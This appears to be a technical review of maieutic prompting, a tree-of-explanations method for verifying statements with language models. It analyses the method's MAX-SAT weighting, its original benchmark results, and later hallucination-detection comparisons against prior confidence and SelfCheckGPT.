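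In the Kirk example with its original two explanations, suppose the verifier labels the Star Trek sentence as contradicting the statement and the space-series sentence as neutral. This leaves three constraints: the two beliefs, weighted 0.80 and 0.45, and the contradiction, weighted 1. If the statement is false, both explanations can be true, so all three constraints hold and the total is 2.25. If the statement is true, the solver does best by marking the Star Trek sentence false, for a total of 1 + 0.45 = 1.45.

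The verdict is still False, but its lead has grown from 0.25 to 0.80 and the solver no longer has to deny that Kirk appears in a space series. Adding the sentence about the spaceship would now raise both totals equally. (These figures count the contradiction once. If the verifier also finds it in the other direction, the totals are 3.25 and 2.45, and the lead is the same.)

The improvement comes from dropping the assumption that every explanation supports the answer the model wrote it for. The likelihood-based links rely on that assumption, and a low consistency weight only weakens a link without reversing it. In the travel example, one of the explanations that GPT-3 wrote for False supports the statement. The likelihood-based version would still count it as a reason for False, whereas a verifier that understood the two sentences would link it to True.

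The verifier can also connect sentences from different branches. In the war tree, "In any conflict there is a winner and a loser" contradicts the explanation that many past wars had no declared victor. The first sentence is at the second level on the True side, and the explanation is at the first level on the False side. Without the verifier's constraint, they could affect each other only through the sentences between them.

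Every relation gets a fixed weight of 1, while belief weights cannot exceed 1 and are usually smaller, so when a single relation clashes with a single belief, the solver drops the belief. The fixed weight also discards the verifier's confidence, so a doubtful contradiction counts as much as an obvious one. Mitchell and colleagues kept the NLI model's confidence in the weights, discarded relations below a threshold, and added a setting for how much weight to give the NLI model relative to the question-answering model. The best values differed between tasks, and finding them required validation data with known answers. The fixed weight used by Jung and colleagues avoids the need for such data.

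Missing relations can be as damaging as wrong ones. The Star Trek sentence contradicts the statement only for a reader who knows that Star Trek and Star Wars are separate fictional worlds. An NLI model without this information could reasonably label the pair "neutral". No constraint would then include the statement, so both verdicts would score 1.25 and the choice between them would be arbitrary. The same can happen with any claim whose connection to an explanation depends on a fact that is in neither sentence.

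The abstract of *Maieutic Prompting* calls the method "fully unsupervised", but "without training on the task" would be more accurate. The original description is correct in that Jung and colleagues did not train the language model on true-or-false labels from the benchmarks. However, the verifier learned from sentence pairs that people had labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and the prompt contains six solved examples. The distinction matters because Jung and colleagues found that the verifier improved accuracy.

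### The margin as a possible score

The method reports only the winning verdict. In the Kirk example, 2.05 against 1.80 and 2.25 against 1.45 both come out as False, although the second result is much clearer. The difference between the two totals,

M = S(True) − S(False),

would preserve this information. It is −0.25 in the first case and −0.80 in the second. The sign gives the verdict, and the size is the additional constraint weight that the solver would have to give up to reach the opposite one.

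Computing the margin takes two solver runs, one with the statement fixed as true and one with it fixed as false. In PySAT, a user can fix the statement's value by adding a hard constraint, which every solution must satisfy. The library's version of RC2 returns a cost, the total weight of the constraints that the best solution leaves unsatisfied. The margin is the cost with the statement false minus the cost with the statement true, which in the first Kirk example is 0.45 − 0.70 = −0.25. For trees this small, the extra run takes almost no time compared with generating the explanations.

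Jung and colleagues suggest something close to this in their limitations section, where they propose the sum of satisfied weights as a score. That sum grows with the tree, which is a drawback when ranking different statements. A statement with many accepted explanations on both sides can have a high total for either verdict and still be nearly tied. The margin cancels whatever the two verdicts have in common, but it can still grow with the number of explanations, so a fair comparison might require dividing it by the total weight of all constraints. The sizes of the margins in the Kirk example would then be 0.25 / 2.50 = 0.10 and 0.80 / 2.25 = 0.36.

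A researcher could use such a score to rank statements from most to least suspect and compute AUROC. A user could also have a person check the close decisions.

The margin is not a probability. In ConCoRD, a model's confidence p in an answer enters as the odds p / (1 − p), and the solver looks for the assignment with the largest product of such factors, which is also the one with the largest sum of their logarithms. *Language Models with Rationality* likewise defines a probability distribution over sets of beliefs, so that its MAX-SAT solution is the most probable set. The weights in maieutic prompting have no such probabilistic basis. When the model's probabilities for a sentence and its negation move from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.99 and 0.01, the belief weight rises only from 0.80 to 0.98, while the logarithm of the odds roughly doubles, from 2.2 to 4.6. Only a test on labelled statements could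 therefore establish how often a verdict with a margin of 0.80 is correct. Hou and colleagues later replaced the MAX-SAT step with probabilistic inference.

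## What the original experiments found

Jung and colleagues ran their experiments in 2022 on a single model, the GPT-3 version text-davinci-001. On all three main benchmarks, maieutic prompting beat the other prompting methods by a wide margin and came close to models trained for the task. Because text-davinci-001 is long outdated, the differences between methods are more informative than the scores.

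### The three benchmarks

Com2Sense consists of pairs of nearly identical statements with opposite labels. In one pair, the true statement is that a mop is better than a broom for milk dropped on the floor, and the false one replaces the milk with cereal. For *COM2SENSE*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2021) paid crowd workers a bonus for each statement that fooled a language model, and discarded pairs in which neither statement did. The dataset has 804 pairs for training, 402 for development and 2,779 for testing. People labelled 96.5% of a sample of single statements correctly.

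CommonsenseQA 2.0, the source of the butterfly example, came from an online game. Players wrote yes-or-no questions or assertions and earned extra points when an AI opponent got them wrong. One false assertion is "Drinking milk causes bones to become weaker". Talmor, Yoran and colleagues (*CommonsenseQA 2.0*, 2022) kept 14,343 of almost 145,000 submissions, including 2,544 for development and 2,517 for testing. A majority vote of human players matched the official answer 94.1% of the time.

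*CREAK* (Onoe, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) contains roughly 13,000 claims about people, places and things that have a Wikipedia page. One false claim is that someone can drive from La Jolla to New York City in under two hours. To reject it, a reader has to know that La Jolla is in California and roughly how long it takes to cross a continent. The development and test sets have 1,371 claims each. A small "contrast set" contains true and false versions of the same claim, made with minimal edits. Individual people scored 96.3% on a sample of the development claims.

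### Accuracy against other methods

Every prompting method used the same six solved examples. The table gives percentage accuracy on the development sets. The last column shows models fine-tuned on labelled examples from the same benchmark, with their size in billions of parameters.

| Benchmark | Direct question | Self-consistency | Maieutic prompting | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Com2Sense | 58.1 | 61.4 | 72.5 | 75.1 (UnifiedQA, 3) |
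| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 54.1 | 60.8 | 69.5 | 69.9 (Unicorn, 11) |
| CREAK | 60.3 | 70.5 | 85.2 | 89.5 (T5, 11) |

Generated knowledge prompting scored 59.7% on CommonsenseQA 2.0 and 75.4% on CREAK, where it was the strongest rival. Chain-of-thought prompting scored 59.6% and 64.8%. The abstract of *Maieutic Prompting* claims "up to 20% better accuracy" than earlier prompting methods, which fits maieutic prompting's 20.4-point lead over chain-of-thought prompting on CREAK. Its lead over generated knowledge prompting on CREAK was 9.8 points.

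Jung and colleagues chose the settings of all the prompting methods by their development scores, which makes those scores somewhat optimistic. The effect seems small, judging by maieutic prompting's test scores of 75.0% on Com2Sense, 68.3% on CommonsenseQA 2.0 and 85.3% on CREAK. The paper gives no such scores for the other prompting methods, so the comparison among them rests almost entirely on development data.

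Chance can't explain the differences either. The standard error, which is roughly how much a score would vary with a different sample of items, is about one point for CommonsenseQA 2.0 and CREAK. For Com2Sense, the appendix of *Maieutic Prompting* gives the size of the development set as 402, which is the number of statement pairs. The reported score of 72.5% is impossible on 402 statements, since 291 correct labels give 72.4% and 292 give 72.6%, so it probably covers all 804 statements. The standard error would then be 1.6 points if errors were independent, but they tend to come in pairs, which raises it to about 2. The lead of 11.1 points over self-consistency is still far larger than that.

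### Consistent across pairs, and sometimes consistently wrong

Com2Sense also has a stricter score, pairwise accuracy, which counts a pair only if both statements are labeled correctly. Maieutic prompting reached 68.7% on the test pairs, compared with 51.3% for the fine-tuned UnifiedQA model. Their scores on single statements were much closer, at 75.0% and 71.3%.

These figures also show what kind of mistakes each one made. The two statements in a pair have opposite labels, so a method that gets exactly one right must have given both the same label. The share of such pairs is twice the difference between the two scores:

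- maieutic prompting: 2 × (75.0 − 68.7) = 12.6%;
- UnifiedQA: 2 × (71.3 − 51.3) = 40.0%.

In the remaining pairs, both labels were wrong. That happened in 18.7% of pairs with maieutic prompting and 8.7% with UnifiedQA.

The low rate of identical labels is impressive, because the method builds a separate tree for each statement and never compares the two. But in almost a fifth of the pairs, it labeled the true statement false and the false one true, about twice as often as UnifiedQA did. Anyone who took opposite labels as a sign of reliability would have trusted these answers.

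On the CREAK contrast set, maieutic prompting scored 77.4%, compared with 68.2% for generated knowledge prompting and 64.8% for self-consistency. Jung and colleagues write that their lead "widens substantially" on such paired material. This is true against fine-tuned models, since the 11-billion-parameter T5 went from 4.3 points ahead of maieutic prompting on the ordinary development claims to 2.2 points behind on the contrast set. But on CREAK the lead over the other prompting methods narrowed, from 9.8 points to 9.2 for generated knowledge prompting and from 14.7 to 12.6 for self-consistency.

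Two of the fine-tuned scores in that comparison, 61.5% for RoBERTa and 70.0% for a smaller T5, seem to come from a different version of the contrast set. They match the scores Onoe and colleagues report for 200 claims. Maieutic prompting's 77.4% can't be a score on 200 claims, because each claim would count for 0.5%. It is exactly 387 out of 500, and *Don't Let It Hallucinate* (2025) gives the set's size as 500. Maieutic prompting's large leads over these two models are therefore not a fair comparison.

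### What each part contributes

Jung and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time and measured accuracy on the Com2Sense development set.

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method (depth 2, three explanations per side) | 72.5 |
| Explanations written without a fixed answer | 68.4 |
| Links from word probabilities instead of the NLI model | 65.6 |
| Most probable wording at both levels | 67.2 |
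| Random sampling at both levels | 72.0 |
| Depth 1 | 61.3 |
| Depth 3 | 72.4 |
| One explanation per side | 62.4 |
| Two explanations per side | 66.5 |
| Five explanations per side | 71.5 |
| Ten explanations per side | 72.1 |

Depth made the largest difference. With a single level of explanations, the method scored 61.3%, about the same as a majority vote over 20 chains of thought (61.4%), even though it still used the NLI model and explanations for both answers. One likely reason is pruning, which at depth 1 may leave some statements with few or no explanations. Beyond depth 2 and three explanations per side, the differences could easily be due to chance.

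The NLI model accounts for 6.9 points of the 11.1-point lead over self-consistency, and the remaining 4.2 points are a much less certain advantage. This affects the fairness of the main comparison, because self-consistency did not use a model trained on human-labelled data. A voting method that used the same NLI model to discard irrelevant or contradictory chains would have been a stronger baseline.

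Removing the fixed answer lowers the score by 4.1 points, removing the NLI model by 6.9 and removing the second level by 11.2. These losses add up to 22.2 points, but the full method is only 14.4 points better than a direct question, so they can't be read as shares of the total gain. The parts evidently depend on each other. For instance, an NLI model has little to compare when the tree holds only one or two sentences.

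The paper doesn't test a version that skips the integrity test, or one that replaces the MAX-SAT solver with a simple count of reasons for and against. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain comes from the logical optimisation and how much from having more and better reasons. All these measurements also come from Com2Sense, the least related to encyclopedic facts of the three benchmarks. The NLI model, for example, could matter more or less for sentences about dates and quantities.

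Another experiment varied the prompt, using three sets of solved examples and five orders of the same examples. Maieutic prompting and self-consistency were both much more stable than the other methods tested, and maieutic prompting was slightly more stable than self-consistency.

### True reasons behind wrong answers

The most interesting result for factuality checking comes from ratings by six experts in language processing. They reviewed 100 development questions from CommonsenseQA 2.0, 50 that the method had answered correctly and 50 that it had answered incorrectly. They rated the accepted explanations (those the solver had marked true) for grammar, relevance, factuality and helpfulness in reaching the correct answer. The raters agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

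*Maieutic Prompting* reports that, for the questions with wrong answers, 42% of the accepted explanations were fully factual and 23% were fully helpful towards the correct answer. But the raters gave one rating to all of a question's accepted explanations together, and chose the top rating only if every explanation met the criterion. The 42% therefore probably means about 21 of the 50 questions, and with a sample that small it could easily be 35% or 50%.

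In those cases, the accepted explanations were all true, so checking them in an encyclopedia would not have corrected the wrong verdict. The error must lie in a true reason that has no bearing on the statement, a wrong link between two sentences, or the official answer.

Jung and colleagues favour the last explanation, at least in part. They found that many of these questions had no clear-cut answer and that the accepted explanations made a reasonable case for the other side. The way the dataset was made partly supports this view. Talmor and colleagues used a small statistical model to decide the official answers from players' votes, and in their check, 92% of the questions that passed had the right label. They then filtered the data further, so the final error rate may be lower than 8%. At 8%, wrong labels could account for up to a quarter of the method's mistakes on this benchmark, since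 it got 30.5% of the questions wrong.

Unclear questions should be a smaller problem with factual claims, because a year of birth, for example, is usually either right or wrong. The other 58% of the wrong answers are more worrying for checking facts, because at least one accepted explanation was not factual. The model had judged that explanation consistently, or the solver had kept it, even though it was false or doubtful.

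### How much fact is in CREAK?

On CREAK, a set of claims about real entities, maieutic prompting scored 24.9 points higher than a direct question and 9.8 higher than generated knowledge prompting. This large gain looks like the best evidence that the method works on facts, but most of the claims need some common sense. When Onoe and colleagues sorted 100 of them by hand, only 18% were simple facts to look up, such as whether the Harry Potter series began as books. Another 28% needed only common sense, and 54% needed a mix of the two.

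The paper doesn't break the method's score down by type, so maieutic prompting may have done no better than generated knowledge prompting on the 18% that are simple facts. A gain of 12 points on the other 82% would be enough to produce the overall gain of 9.8.

The facts are also fairly easy. Onoe and colleagues avoided obscure information, started from popular Wikipedia pages and let each writer choose from five entities. They observe that a reader can often guess the answer without knowing the entity well. In one of their experiments, a RoBERTa model trained and tested on claims with the entity names removed still scored 69.2% on the development set, compared with 80.6% when it could see the names and 51.6% for always giving the more common answer. So more than half of the model's gain over that baseline didn't depend on the names. Adding Wikipedia passages raised the score of the model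 that saw the names by only about 4 points on the test set.

Most claims that need factuality checking differ from those in CREAK. Crowd workers wrote CREAK's false claims to be false, whereas a hallucination is a sentence to which a language model assigned a high probability. The same model may well generate explanations that support it when prompted. Onoe and colleagues warn that artificially written claims can differ a lot from those on social media or the web, and say that CREAK is not meant for training general fact-checkers.

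Talmor and colleagues classed about a quarter of a sample of CommonsenseQA 2.0 questions as needing little-known factual knowledge. One example is the false statement "A male seahorse cannot give birth". On such questions, Google snippets raised the accuracy of the fine-tuned Unicorn model from 60.8% to 83.3%. Looking things up therefore helped much more on these questions than on the benchmark as a whole, where the average benefit was small. *Maieutic Prompting* reports only an overall score, so it doesn't show whether maieutic prompting also helped on these questions.

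### StrategyQA

An appendix to *Maieutic Prompting* reports a smaller experiment on StrategyQA, a set of 2,780 yes-or-no questions introduced in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021). The title is a typical question. To answer it, a reader has to work out that they need to know when Aristotle lived and when the laptop was invented, then find both dates and compare them. Each question comes with a breakdown into steps, about three on average, and Wikipedia paragraphs that answer them. People with access to Wikipedia got 87% right.

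GPT-3, which had no such access, scored 56.3% when asked directly, 58.2% with chain-of-thought prompting and 60.7% with maieutic prompting. Jung and colleagues also tried having the model first split the question into two or three smaller ones. With this step, chain-of-thought prompting scored 57.9% and maieutic prompting scored 61.4%.

The lead over chain-of-thought prompting was 2.5 points, or 3.5 with the splitting step, compared with 20.4 on CREAK and 9.9 on CommonsenseQA 2.0. Either lead may be due to chance. *Rethinking with Retrieval* (2023) describes a development set of 229 questions. If Jung and colleagues used the same one, each score has a standard error of about 3.2 points, and the two leads amount to roughly six and eight questions.

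The StrategyQA scores don't establish that the method fails when questions depend on encyclopedic facts, because the questions are hard for two reasons. The model may not know when the laptop was invented, or it may know and not think to compare the dates. Splitting the question should help with the second problem, but it added only 0.7 points to maieutic prompting, which is weak evidence that the model lacks the facts. However, GPT-3 did the splitting itself and may have done it badly.

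Geva and colleagues' results suggest that lack of knowledge is part of the difficulty. Their fine-tuned model's score rose from 63.6% to 70.7% when they gave it the right Wikipedia paragraphs. Paragraphs from an ordinary search didn't help, probably because a question about Aristotle and laptops shares few words with the text that answers it. Jung and colleagues note that a benchmark designed around Wikipedia may not be the best test of a method that relies only on the model's memory.

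The choice of model also matters. Chain-of-thought prompting scored 15 points higher on StrategyQA with the GPT-3 version that Wang and colleagues used in their self-consistency work. Asking text-davinci-001 directly was barely more accurate than always answering no, which scored 53.9% on Geva and colleagues' test set. A model this weak on the questions may not produce enough good explanations for any method of combining them to work.

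The results on CREAK and StrategyQA therefore don't settle whether the method carries over from common sense to facts. The large gain on CREAK could come from the common sense involved in its items, and the small gain on StrategyQA could come from the number of reasoning steps its questions need, the weak model or chance. People wrote the items in both benchmarks, so neither tests the method on a language model's own errors.

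### Newer models on the same benchmarks

No one appears to have published a replication of maieutic prompting on its original benchmarks, with GPT-3 or a later model. Hou and colleagues re-ran the method with newer models, but on other data. Researchers still use the benchmarks for other purposes. For example, *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) trains programs partly on CommonsenseQA 2.0 to predict whether a model's answer is correct, and *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) uses StrategyQA to study chains of thought in small models.

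Newer scores exist for direct questions. In *Vera*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked several OpenAI models whether statements were correct, without solved examples or explanations. The table lists the models' development-set scores beside the 2022 results.

| Model and method | CREAK | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001, direct question | 60.3 | 54.1 | 56.3 |
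| text-davinci-001, maieutic prompting | 85.2 | 69.5 | 60.7 |
| text-davinci-002, direct question | 88.2 | 60.6 | 62.9 |
| ChatGPT, direct question | 91.1 | 71.7 | 67.7 |
| GPT-4, direct question | 91 | 81 | 70 |

The GPT-4 scores are whole numbers and probably come from a sample of about 100 items. The prompts also differed from those of 2022, so small differences mean little. (*Vera* has scores for Com2Sense too, but there the models had to pick the true statement from each pair, which is easier than judging one statement at a time.)

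On CREAK, the next version of the model, text-davinci-002, did better with one direct question than text-davinci-001 had done with maieutic prompting, which took up to 54 calls. Much of the 24.9-point gain from maieutic prompting therefore probably came from making up for how poorly the older model answered direct questions, since that model already had most of the knowledge. On CommonsenseQA 2.0, text-davinci-002 was still 8.9 points behind the older model with maieutic prompting when asked directly, and ChatGPT was the first to overtake it.

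These scores leave the method fewer errors to correct. When asked directly, text-davinci-001 mislabeled about 40% of the CREAK claims, and many of those errors disappeared once it had to give reasons. ChatGPT got only 9% wrong. If its remaining errors are mostly about facts it doesn't know or has learned incorrectly, asking it for more reasons will help much less. But nobody seems to have tried the method on the newer models here, so the scores don't show that it has become useless.

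## The direct test on scientific and general-knowledge claims

Hou and colleagues tested maieutic prompting on a language model's own mistakes, as one of the existing methods they compared with a new method of their own. They first posted the paper in June 2024 and published it at the language-processing conference NAACL in 2025. With GPT-3.5, maieutic prompting caught fewer than half as many false statements as the model's prior confidence, which takes a single question to measure.

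### Two collections of ChatGPT's mistakes

Both datasets in the comparison consist of ChatGPT answers that people checked against outside sources. FELM-Science is the science and technology part of *FELM*, a larger collection by Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023). Its questions come from Quora, from exams in subjects such as college chemistry and econometrics, and from web pages that list ChatGPT's failures. The 125 answers contain 683 sentences. Two expert annotators searched for evidence on each sentence and settled disagreements in discussion with a reviewer. They marked 101 sentences, or 14.8%, as wrong.

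In one example from the wider FELM collection, ChatGPT said the first woman to receive a doctorate in computer science was Barbara Liskov, in 1968, but Mary Kenneth Keller had received hers in 1965. Unlike a commonsense error, this mistake can't be caught by everyday reasoning, because both answers sound equally sensible.

Hou and colleagues use the name FactCheckGPT for data from *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023). Annotators split 94 answers on general topics into claims that each state one fact and make sense alone. "It does not have a king", for example, becomes a claim about Canada. Of 661 claims worth checking, 159 were false and 30 remained undecided after a manual search. The guidelines exclude obvious common knowledge, such as that the sun rises in the east, but the 17 items the annotators excluded were 16 opinions and one sentence that made no claim.

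Many of the claims concern obscure facts. For 222 of the 661, automatically retrieved web passages did not settle whether the claim was true, and the annotators had to search further. More than half of these claims turned out to be true, and they involved specialist knowledge or facts that few people outside a particular country or company would know. A language model without access to sources has to rely on what it learned in training to judge such claims.

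The share of false claims does not indicate how often ChatGPT is wrong in ordinary use, because Wang and colleagues looked for bad answers. They took some from known failures and kept others only if an automatic check found support for less than a fifth of their claims. In the group they collected themselves, 38 of 39 answers contained an error.

### The models and the rival methods

Hou and colleagues used two models: GPT-3.5-turbo-0125, a version of the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much smaller open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The figures below are for GPT-3.5. ChatGPT had written the answers, so GPT-3.5 was checking them for errors made by a closely related model. Chen and colleagues suggest that models typically have more trouble detecting their own errors.

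The competing methods included prior confidence, chain-of-thought prompting and SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) designed to detect hallucinations without any outside source.

SelfCheckGPT assumes that a model's answers to a repeated question will tend to agree on facts it has learned and differ on details it makes up. The program sends the original question to the model another 20 times in the main experiments, with random sampling so that the answers can differ. It then takes one sentence from the first answer and asks a language model whether each new answer supports that sentence. A yes counts as 0, a no as 1, and anything else as 0.5. The average is the sentence's hallucination score, so 15 no's and 5 yeses give 0.75.

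Manakul and colleagues also tried other ways of comparing the answers, including an NLI model, but this yes-or-no version worked best, and Hou and colleagues used it. Like maieutic prompting, SelfCheckGPT looks for agreement within a model's own output, but it compares answers that the model wrote freely, whereas maieutic prompting makes the model argue for both verdicts. A misconception that appears in every answer will pass SelfCheckGPT's test, but a prompt ending in "False, because" might at least elicit the objection.

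### High accuracy, few errors caught

On FELM-Science, maieutic prompting had 82.6% accuracy and an F1 of 27.2%. Prior confidence had slightly lower accuracy, at 81.6%, but a much higher F1, at 42.1%. Chain-of-thought prompting had an F1 of 28.6%, about as weak as maieutic prompting's. On FactCheckGPT, maieutic prompting had 72.2% accuracy and an F1 of 35.0%, compared with 71.5% and 53.6% for prior confidence.

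The two measures disagree because most statements are true, so a method that rarely flags anything can still be accurate. Accuracy and F1 together are enough to work out how many false statements a method caught. Let t be the share of all statements that are false and correctly flagged, and e the error rate, which is 1 minus the accuracy. The errors are either missed false statements or wrongly flagged true ones, and F1 can be written as

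F1 = 2t / (2t + e), which gives t = F1 · e / (2(1 − F1)).

For maieutic prompting on FELM-Science, t = 0.272 × 0.174 / (2 × 0.728) = 0.0325, so the false statements it correctly flagged made up about 3.2% of the dataset. The same calculation gives 6.7% for prior confidence and 12.0% for Hou and colleagues' own method, which breaks a statement into related claims and combines the model's confidence in all of them. On FactCheckGPT, the figures are 7.5% for maieutic prompting and 16.5% for prior confidence.

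The next table converts these results into numbers per 1,000 statements, assuming that 14.8% of the statements in FELM-Science and 24.1% in FactCheckGPT are false, as in the original datasets. It also includes two trivial methods that each give every statement the same label.

| Dataset and method | False, caught | False, missed | True, wrongly flagged | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
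| FELM-Science: everything true | 0 | 148 | 0 | 85.2 | 0 |
| FELM-Science: everything false | 148 | 0 | 852 | 14.8 | 25.8 |
| FELM-Science: maieutic prompting | 33 | 115 | 59 | 82.6 | 27.2 |
| FELM-Science: prior confidence | 67 | 81 | 103 | 81.6 | 42.1 |
| FactCheckGPT: everything true | 0 | 241 | 0 | 75.9 | 0 |
| FactCheckGPT: everything false | 241 | 0 | 759 | 24.1 | 38.8 |
| FactCheckGPT: maieutic prompting | 75 | 166 | 112 | 72.2 | 35.0 |
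| FactCheckGPT: prior confidence | 165 | 76 | 209 | 71.5 | 53.6 |

Maieutic prompting finds about 22% of the false claims in FELM-Science and 31% of those in FactCheckGPT, compared with 45% and 68% for prior confidence. Calling every claim true is more accurate than either method, so accuracy is nearly useless for judging them. F1 is also flawed, because calling every claim false scores 25.8% on FELM-Science and 38.8% on FactCheckGPT. Maieutic prompting's F1 is barely above that baseline on FELM-Science and below it on FactCheckGPT.

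Maieutic prompting still did better than guessing. On FELM-Science, it flagged 91 of every 1,000 statements, and 33 of those were false. The same number of random flags would have caught about 13. On FactCheckGPT, 75 of its 187 flags were on false statements, compared with 45 for random flags. A low F1 can also come from flagging too many statements. When Chen and colleagues had the open model Vicuna-33B look for errors in the same science answers, it flagged almost everything, which gave it a recall of 90.2%, a precision of 14.3% and an F1 of 24.7%.

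The table depends on assumed shares of false statements, which are uncertain. Hou and colleagues filtered the FELM sentences before using them. *Factcheck-Bench* gives inconsistent figures. It counts 159 false claims among 661, or 24.1% (25.2% without the 30 undecided claims). But in its comparison of fact-checkers, the trivial method that calls everything false has a precision of 19%, which would mean about 126 false claims. At 19%, the trivial method's F1 would be about 32%, and maieutic prompting would score slightly higher.

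The reported scores still give a range for the share of false statements. For every method, the share is at least t, because t counts only false statements, and at most t + e, because every false statement is either caught or counted in the error rate. Together, the figures above put the share between 12.0% and 20.7% for FELM-Science and between 16.5% and 35.3% for FactCheckGPT. Each method's recall depends on this share, but the ratio between two methods' recall does not. Prior confidence caught 2.1 times as many false statements as maieutic prompting on FELM-Science and 2.2 times as many on FactCheckGPT.

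These ratios are unlikely to be due to chance. On the unfiltered FELM-Science data, they would correspond to roughly 22 of 101 false sentences caught, against 46 for prior confidence. Sentences from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together, so the numbers are less certain than they look, but a gap of that size would probably remain after accounting for this. The one-point lead in accuracy comes to about seven sentences and means very little.

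### How much the cut-off explains

The comparison favoured methods that produce a graded score, because Hou and colleagues chose the cut-off between "flagged" and "not flagged" that gave those methods the highest F1. Maieutic prompting as published gives only a verdict, so it had no cut-off to adjust, although the margin between the solver's two totals could have served as a score.

Flagging fewer statements could account for most of the F1 gap between maieutic prompting and prior confidence. As a rough calculation, if we randomly discarded prior confidence's flags until it wrongly flagged no more true statements than maieutic prompting did, we would keep 57% of them on FELM-Science and 54% on FactCheckGPT. Its F1 would then fall from 42.1% to about 31% on FELM-Science, which is about 11 of the 15 points between the two methods. On FactCheckGPT, it would fall from 53.6% to about 40%, which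 is 13 or 14 of the 19 points.

These are probably overestimates, because a sensible user would keep the flagged statements in which the model had least confidence, and so lose fewer real errors than by discarding flags at random. Even with random discarding, prior confidence would catch 38 false statements per 1,000 on FELM-Science and 88 on FactCheckGPT, compared with 33 and 75 for maieutic prompting. But those leads are small and disappear if the share of false statements was above about 16% in FELM-Science or 27% in FactCheckGPT.

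The test is therefore good evidence that maieutic prompting, used as published, accepts too many false statements of this kind, but much weaker evidence that the tree contains less information than the answer to a direct question. The second point may not matter much to someone choosing a method, since a tree can take 54 calls to the model and nothing in these results suggests that the extra calls help.

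Results in *FELM* also suggest that ChatGPT's verdicts leave out much of the information in its probabilities. Chen and colleagues showed ChatGPT a whole answer and asked it to list the sentences with errors. On the science answers, its F1 was 4.1% and its recall 2.9%. F1 rose to 17.0% when the program first split the sentences into single claims. In Hou and colleagues' test, prior confidence with a chosen cut-off reached an F1 of 42.1%. The two tests used different model versions, filtering and question forms, so the cut-off can't account for the whole gap, but a gap this large is hard to explain without it.

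Maieutic prompting's 27.2% compares better with the scores for other plain verdicts. In Chen and colleagues' test, GPT-4, a stronger model, scored 19.7% when it only listed the wrong sentences and 25.2% when it reasoned first. The same differences in set-up apply, so these scores don't show that maieutic prompting with GPT-3.5 outperforms GPT-4.

Chain-of-thought prompting's 28.6% has two possible explanations. It normally ends in a plain verdict too, so it may have suffered from the same lack of a cut-off. Or writing out reasons may simply not help GPT-3.5 with facts. Chen and colleagues' figures give some support to the second explanation, because they compare verdicts with verdicts. Reasoning first left ChatGPT's F1 on the science sentences almost unchanged, at 3.9% instead of 4.1%, and when the program split the sentences into claims, it correctly flagged no errors at all. (GPT-4 did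 gain from reasoning on whole sentences, though not on single claims.)

### Borrowed prompts and old models

Hou and colleagues ran maieutic prompting with the prompts written for CREAK. Most of CREAK's claims take some common sense to judge, while the science sentences in FELM come from longer answers and can be technical. Solved examples about econometrics or chemistry might have produced more specific explanations.

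How much they would have helped is unknown. *Maieutic Prompting* found that changing the examples made little difference to accuracy, which suggests a small effect. But those experiments varied the prompt for one benchmark, and nobody has measured what happens when the examples come from a different kind of material. Writing six new examples would not take long, and a user with science claims to check would surely do it.

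The NLI model may have performed poorly as well. Wang and colleagues used a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI to classify whether a passage of web evidence supported a FactCheckGPT claim, refuted it or was irrelevant, and it was right in 60.7% of cases. The original verifier in maieutic prompting is a model of the same type. It could well be more accurate than this, because one-sentence explanations are shorter and cleaner than web passages, but it clearly can't be assumed to infer the right verdict on these claims from an explanation.

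Both language models are now old, and Llama-3-8B was small even when it was new. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) asked several models to judge 900 answers to quiz-like questions, with short reference answers for comparison. People had found errors in 401 of the answers. Given the same prompt, Llama-3-8B missed 260 of those and the newer GPT-5.4 missed 47. Maieutic prompting should be harder still, because it asks a model to judge its own explanations without a reference answer. A newer model would make fewer mistakes in building the tree, but it would also have better prior confidence, so the gap between the two methods could widen or narrow.

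Hou and colleagues, who ran the test, had an interest in showing that their own method was better, and researchers usually put more work into their own method than into its rivals. That is a reason to be careful with their method's lead over maieutic prompting. It is less of a reason to doubt the comparison between maieutic prompting and prior confidence, since both were baselines and the researchers had no obvious stake in which won. The same caution applies to the original results in favour of maieutic prompting, which came from its inventors.

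### The missing biographies

Hou and colleagues also used a third dataset, WikiBio, but report no result for maieutic prompting on it. A result would have been useful because biographies are full of dates, places and career details, the kind of fact that common sense helps with least.

Manakul and colleagues built a dataset to test SelfCheckGPT by having GPT-3 write Wikipedia-style articles about 238 subjects, mostly people. They chose subjects with long existing Wikipedia articles so that none would be very obscure. Human annotators then labelled 1,908 sentences and judged 27.0% accurate, 33.1% partly false and 39.9% entirely made up.

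Because 73% of the sentences in these biographies are false, the baselines are the reverse of those on the other datasets. Calling everything true would be right only 27% of the time, while calling everything false would give an F1 of 84.4%. If maieutic prompting had caught 31% of the false sentences, as it did on FactCheckGPT, and had never flagged a true one, its F1 would still have been only 47%. A method that accepts most statements would therefore do badly here on both accuracy and F1. Whether maieutic prompting would have accepted most of them is unknown, since it could behave differently on text with so many errors.

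Manakul and colleagues measured how well SelfCheckGPT ranked false sentences above true ones in this data. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 93.4%, compared with 83.2% for GPT-3's average word probabilities. A random ranking would score 73.0%, the share of sentences that were false. The articles suited SelfCheckGPT because invented details about a person's life usually change each time a model generates them.

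### How far to trust the labels

Evaluations depend on accurate labels, and recent work has found serious problems with the labels in this field. Valjakka and colleagues studied benchmarks in which a program decides whether an answer is a hallucination by comparing it with a short reference answer. Such a program often marks a correct answer as false because the answer includes a true detail that isn't in the reference. When they told GPT-5.4 to check whether the reference supported each answer, it wrongly marked 381 of the 900 answers as hallucinations and missed only 4 hallucinations. When they told it to look for contradictions and false details instead, it wrongly marked 76 and missed 47.

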